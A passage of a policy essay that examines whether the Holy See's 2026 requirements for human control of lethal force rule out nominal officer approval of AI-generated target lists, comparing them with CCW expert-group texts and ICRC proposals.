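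In a moral crumple zone, someone is unfairly held responsible for a death. This differs from the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible. If the captain approves the baker's name after two minutes, her signature makes her easy to blame. Investigators can find it in seconds, but they would have to work much harder to trace the decision to send her 240 names or to hide the reasons for each score. Her superiors may therefore benefit from keeping her in the process even if she doesn't change who dies.

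Elish's concept comes from case histories, so it cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame. It also should not excuse every operator. An officer who had all the evidence and two hours to read it, but approved a strike without doing so, had control and neglected to use it. To distinguish undeserved blame from neglect, investigators have to find out what the operator could have known and done.

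### What helps

Training may reduce automation bias. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. But the cadets took the test three years after the public and had done better in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training caused the difference. They add that an army can undo the benefits of training by issuing procedures that tell staff to trust a program more than its accuracy justifies.

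Better displays can also help, though not always as their designers intend. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between participants' trust in the program and their trust in human officers, and the researchers say it encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. It also made participants more willing to approve strikes that the program recommended, which is better only if the recommendations are good. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people verify the output themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

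Some evidence supports slowing people down before they act on a machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI. Some had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or give their own answer first. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received it at once with an explanation, but they also liked these arrangements least. Choosing ingredients is very different from choosing targets, and an army under time pressure would have a strong reason to remove such delays.

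The length of the list may matter more than any of this. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest that the law might allow strikes using such software only against high-value targets, or presume a strike illegal if civilian deaths exceeded a fixed number. Either rule would leave officers with fewer names to consider, though Shereshevsky admits that it might tempt the other side to hide among civilians. Without some limit, if the captain needs 20 minutes to examine a file properly, 240 names take her 80 hours. To finish in eight hours, the army must find nine more officers or cut her list to 24, and either way it gives up much of the speed it bought the program for.

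## Whether the Holy See's requirements exclude nominal control

The Holy See explicitly rejected nominal control in its position paper of November 2026. Its requirements would plainly rule out a system that gave officers 20 seconds for each name. It is less clear that the requirements would rule out a system that gave officers two minutes, or one in which officers had plenty of time but had stopped paying attention.

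### What the earlier statements left open

Before 2026 the Holy See mostly asserted that people must control weapons, without explaining how to tell whether they did. In September 2023 Archbishop Gallagher repeated the demand for "adequate, meaningful and consistent" oversight at the General Assembly, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). The Holy See Mission in New York asked for norms under which autonomous weapons would be "controlled solely by humans". Taken literally, that phrase describes weapons that are not autonomous. These statements did not clearly exclude nominal control, since a general whose officers approved every name on a list could have agreed with them.

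Leo XIV's encyclical came closer to excluding nominal control by using the word "effective". But only the Holy See's position paper set a condition that an army could fail even if a person had approved every attack. It required that the person have a real opportunity to refuse.

### How well the requirements match the causes

The table pairs the main causes of nominal control with the requirements that come closest to preventing them.

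| Cause | Requirement | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The list is too long for the time available | Speed must not be the supreme criterion, and nominal supervision is not control where the pace makes intervention impossible | Partial, because there is no minimum time |
| The officer cannot see why the program chose a target | Whoever authorises force must consider the context and the system's limits, and the encyclical excludes "opaque" processes | Complete, if one reads the two texts together |
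| The program is usually right, so the officer has stopped checking | Control must be "self-aware" | Missing in practice, because there is no training or test |
| Superiors question refusals but not approvals | Procedures must give a real opportunity to refuse | Complete in principle |
| A refused name comes back on the next shift | Control must be "effective" | Partial, because the Holy See only implies it |
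| A commander sets the score above which names go on the list | Whoever authorises force must consider the foreseeable consequences | Partial, because it is unclear whether this means the commander or the officer |

The Holy See's requirements address automation bias least well. The Holy See has not proposed any procedure to keep an officer "self-aware" after a thousand sound recommendations in a row. It could have asked armies to make officers record their own view of the evidence before they see the program's recommendation, which reduced mistakes in the experiment with meal ingredients.

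The Holy See's requirements also address opacity only if the encyclical is counted. The position paper's requirement concerns the system's limits in general. An officer who knows that a program performs badly in snow may still not know why it picked a particular man. Leo's ban on delegating the decision to "opaque" processes addresses this problem for Catholics, but a negotiator in Geneva who had only the summary of the position paper could miss it.

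### A hundred targets in an hour

Suppose software proposes 100 targets in an hour and two officers have to approve or refuse them. The officers have 120 minutes between them, or 72 seconds per target. If a proper check takes five minutes, they can properly check only 24 of the 100.

The Holy See's rule forbids the army to attack those 76 targets until somebody has had a real chance to question and refuse each attack. The army could keep them for later, but the two officers would then need another three hours and ten minutes, by which time some of the people would have moved and the officers would have to check the evidence again. If the software keeps proposing 100 targets an hour, another 76 will join the queue every hour, and most of the queued targets will have to lapse.

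The rule slows approvals much more than refusals. An officer who recognises a school in the photograph can reject the target in ten seconds, since nobody needs protection from a hasty refusal. If the two officers rejected 40 targets at 15 seconds each, they would use ten minutes and still have time to check 22 others properly.

Their commander would object that one of the unchecked targets may be a rocket crew about to fire on a town. The officers can check urgent targets first, but if the software decides which targets are urgent, it also decides which ones a person checks. That is less serious than deciding who dies, because the officers can still refuse.

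The commander might also dispute the five minutes. Forty seconds of video may be enough to judge a launcher that has just fired from an empty field, while judging a man in a block of flats may take an hour. If 30 of the targets are lorries in one military column, an officer who has studied the column has arguably judged them all. These are good reasons not to write a fixed time into a treaty, but without one the commander can claim that 72 seconds is enough for every target, and point out that her officers refused three targets in the last hour.

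The Holy See's wording is better read as requiring enough time to challenge a machine's recommendation, not just to refuse it. In the summary by Vatican News, it rejects nominal supervision where the pace makes intervention "impossible", and the intervention in question includes challenging the recommendation. An officer cannot challenge a conclusion drawn from intercepted calls that she has had no time to read. The wording gives some support to a looser reading, since she could press a "refuse" button within 72 seconds, and a government that wanted to keep its speed would argue for that reading.

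Finally, she objects that if the list is mostly accurate, many of the 76 are enemy fighters who will live to attack her troops. The Holy See has accepted this harm in principle by denying that speed is the supreme criterion, but it has not tried to estimate how large the harm would be.

### How to tell a real opportunity from a nominal one

The Holy See has not said how to measure whether officers have a real opportunity to refuse. The simplest measure would compare how often they refuse with how often the program is wrong. If later investigation shows that one name in ten is a mistake, officers who examine 100 names properly should refuse about ten. If they refuse none, their review is worth very little, however long it takes. But if the program makes only one mistake in a thousand names, a careful officer might refuse none for days, so a low refusal rate alone proves little.

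Airports use a better method, in which software inserts false images of guns and bombs into luggage X-rays and records whether the screeners notice. An army could likewise put fictitious targets into the queue, with a safeguard to stop anyone from attacking them. This would show whether officers catch mistakes at their actual working speed. It would also reveal automation bias, which neither a longer time limit nor a better display can rule out.

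Outsiders would still find it hard to verify any of this. The Holy See asked for operating logs, but Vatican News mentions no requirement that anyone outside the army read them. It does report that the Holy See listed verifying arms control agreements among the good uses of AI, so the Holy See had verification in mind, though not for this purpose. In October Leo called for independent oversight of AI in general, but he did not propose a body with access to targeting records.

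Governments would resist such access. At the expert group's last session in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Targeting logs are even more sensitive, because they show what an army knows about its enemy and how it found out. The ICRC visits prisoners of war and reports confidentially to the government holding them. A similar arrangement might work for logs, but governments would have to agree to it.

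Defenders of the Holy See can answer that a moral authority should state the standard and leave the thresholds to negotiators. The Catechism does this when it requires "serious prospects of success" for a defensive war without giving a percentage. The Vatican has no targeting staff, and a time limit that suited one program might be wrong for the next. A fixed limit could even do harm. If a treaty required five minutes for each target, an army could put a timer on the screen, and bored officers would wait for it to run out instead of examining the target.

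This defence also has a moral version. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a personal essay on the organisation's blog, warns that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can obscure what people are deciding, and it treats the targeting of people by machines as a moral line. On that view, negotiators who bargained over seconds would already have accepted that the question is how little a person may do.

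These are good arguments against setting a number, but weaker ones against requiring a test. The Holy See is a party to the Convention as well as a moral authority, and it has gone into details such as operating logs and failing communications. If the Geneva texts leave control undefined, the armies that operate the weapons will define it. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that states should decide on the "specific forms and methods" of control themselves, according to another United Nations transcript. The Holy See could ask governments to show, before they use such software, that their officers catch its mistakes at working speed. It could leave the pass mark to the negotiators.

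### Whether a ban on autonomous weapons reaches targeting software

The Holy See seems to have had decision-support systems in mind when it wrote about control. A homing missile makes no recommendations and has no interface through which an officer could question one. But Leo's sentence in the encyclical is about the decision to use lethal force, whatever machine an army uses. The refusal condition therefore applies, as a moral requirement, to the two officers and their 100 targets.

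The moratorium and prohibition that the Holy See wants, however, apply to autonomous weapons, and a program such as Lavender is not an autonomous weapon as long as an officer approves its targets.

Before delegates adopted the expert group's description of autonomous weapons, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told them it was based on what a system can do. He said the group had rejected proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. The description would therefore cover a drone that can find and attack targets by itself, even if its operator had set it to ask for approval, but not a program that sends names to an officer, who passes them to a pilot. Officers using the two systems could each spend 72 seconds on a target, with the same evidence, and the future instrument would cover only the drone.

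Nominal approval could also take a weapon outside the description, because the text makes an exception involving a "specific group of targets". OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean campaigner's account of the session, reports that Pakistan feared this wording would cover any group that fitted a profile, such as men in uniform carrying weapons. A machine that picked its own victims from such a group would then escape the rules. Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the ICRC asked for "group of specific targets" instead, but the negotiating group kept the original wording.

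The chair tried to address the concern by recording how he understood the exception. In his reading, the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must "have themselves determined" the group, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation, and a category from which the machine chooses does not count as such a group.

But suppose the two officers approve all 100 targets and load them into a drone that attacks without asking again. Their government could say that its personnel had determined the group, so the drone was not an autonomous weapon. Opponents could reply that officers who accept a program's list have determined nothing themselves. The Holy See's rejection of nominal supervision would support this reply, but that rejection is in a position paper and the chair's explanation is in a meeting record, and the description that governments adopted includes neither.

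### The limits the Red Cross wants

The ICRC takes a more practical approach. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limit the others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. In May 2021 it also recommended effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Its advocacy paper of June 2026 presents the limits as a way for operators to keep control and judgment, but does not list supervision among them.

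Most of these limits concern things people can count. An investigator can establish afterwards that a drone flew for six hours when its limit was two. The limit on scale is especially relevant to nominal control because it could restrict a weapon to, say, five strikes in one operation, and a commander can think about five strikes in advance much more easily than 100. The Holy See's published requirements contain no comparable limit.

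Limits on the type of target also address a problem that has little to do with the officer, which is that a target may lose its military status before the weapon strikes. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and be back in ordinary use by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object. Earlier drafts had included this restriction, and the ICRC complained that the July 2026 draft had dropped it and contained no ban on targeting people. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the ICRC was still calling for such a ban after the November conference.

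The ICRC's limits do not require what the Holy See considers most important, a person's decision about a particular use of lethal force. Under them, an officer could choose an area and a duration from a menu in two minutes without thinking about the crews of the tanks the weapon would find. The limits also apply only to autonomous weapons, so they would not shorten a target list that a decision-support system produced.

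The two approaches would work well together. Limits on scale would keep the number of attacks low enough that officers had time to refuse them. The refusal condition would stop an army from treating limits set in the morning as a decision about everyone the weapon killed that afternoon.

### The expert group's elements of September 2026

The expert group adopted its elements for an instrument on 4 September 2026. The chair had circulated a revised draft the day before, according to UNODA's document list. The most important sentence on the human role begins, "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement". They must use it to determine which measures are necessary to comply with humanitarian law, and they must "implement such measures in practice".

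OhmyNews reports that Ireland and Norway pushed for this sentence for days after losing an argument about word order. The December 2025 draft that the GGE on LAWS worked from used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the September session this became "control and human judgment". Egypt objected that control is meaningful only when a person has exercised judgment, and that putting control first might let a state claim to comply by fitting a safety device. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also wanted to keep judgment first. The United States led Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea in supporting the new order, which prevailed. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also says that the United States wanted flexibility in the passages on human judgment.

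The added sentence is useful because a safety device alone would not satisfy it. A person has to work out what the law requires and put it into effect, for instance by narrowing the area in which a drone may search for targets. All 128 parties, including the United States and Russia, have accepted this text, though it is not binding. They have not all accepted the Holy See's own requirements.

But the sentence requires judgment about measures, not about targets. If an officer concludes that no civilians will be in a valley and therefore confines a drone to it for six hours, she has exercised judgment and acted on it. She need not consider any of the attacks the drone then makes. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text did not require "constant direct human control" and allowed autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand. Other governments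 may not have shared this reading, but the sentence on judgment does not contradict it.

The text is also weaker than the Holy See's requirements on what the person must know. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair said that it was hard to ensure that people understood a system. The revised draft therefore required only that they be able to understand it. A good manual that nobody had read might meet that standard, but it would not meet the Holy See's, which requires the person who authorises force to take the system's limits into account. The final text also omits traceability and explainability, as Human Rights Watch reported. An officer needs an explanation to question a system's recommendation, and an investigator needs a record to find out whether the officer could have questioned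 it.

The quoted sentence omits the requirement that an officer be able to refuse. If the expert group builds its instrument on these elements by 2028, the Holy See will have to get that requirement added to them.

### Whether requiring a human decision legitimises automated killing

The Holy See's demand for a human decision may help make automated killing respectable. A government could let software choose its targets, have an officer approve each one, and announce that it had met the pope's standard. The officer's approval would reassure the public and perhaps the officer too. If the Holy See had simply condemned such software without mentioning human control, the government could not have claimed to meet its standard.

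Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, makes this argument about civilian government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software in areas such as courts and public services. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimize faulty software without making it safe. The argument applies fairly easily to weapons. An officer with 72 seconds for each target is no better able to oversee software than an official with a pile of benefit claims, and the people affected by her decisions cannot appeal.

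Critics have raised a similar objection to the law of war as a whole. In *The Legitimation of Violence* (1994), Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand argue that it has done more to justify violence than to restrain it, because governments wrote rules that left them free to do what they thought militarily necessary. But few people would abolish the rules that protect prisoners because those rules make the rest of war look lawful. The objection succeeds only if a rule does more to excuse killing than to prevent it.

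The refusal condition strengthens the Holy See's position considerably. Under the statements of 2021 or 2023, a government could have called almost any review "adequate". With the condition, a signature is not enough unless the government can show that its officers had a real chance to refuse. Critics of a targeting program can quote the Holy See against a government that relies on a signature alone.

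However, they can do this only if they know how the officers worked. The government will say that the opportunity was real, and it holds the records that could prove otherwise. The public knows about Lavender largely because insiders talked to journalists.

Green would put the burden of proof on the government. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight worked, and the public could review both. For targeting software, some of the evidence would have to stay secret, so a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector might review it instead. The Holy See has not asked for such a requirement, but nothing in its position rules one out, and it would make the refusal condition much harder to fake.

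The objection also applies to officers who do their job well. Suppose the two officers check 24 targets an hour, refuse four and approve 20. If others take over when their shift ends, the army can make 480 strikes a day. The officers consider each strike and can refuse any target, but they cannot refuse the campaign as a whole. It is possible that nobody has considered whether to kill 480 people a day, since that number follows from the speed of the software and the size of the staff.

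For that, the Holy See has to rely on its other teaching, especially Leo's view that only self-defence in the strictest sense can justify war. Its proposed prohibition would help little, because it probably does not cover the software these officers use. A government that rejects Leo's view of war could therefore satisfy the refusal condition for every name and still kill on a scale impossible without the machine.
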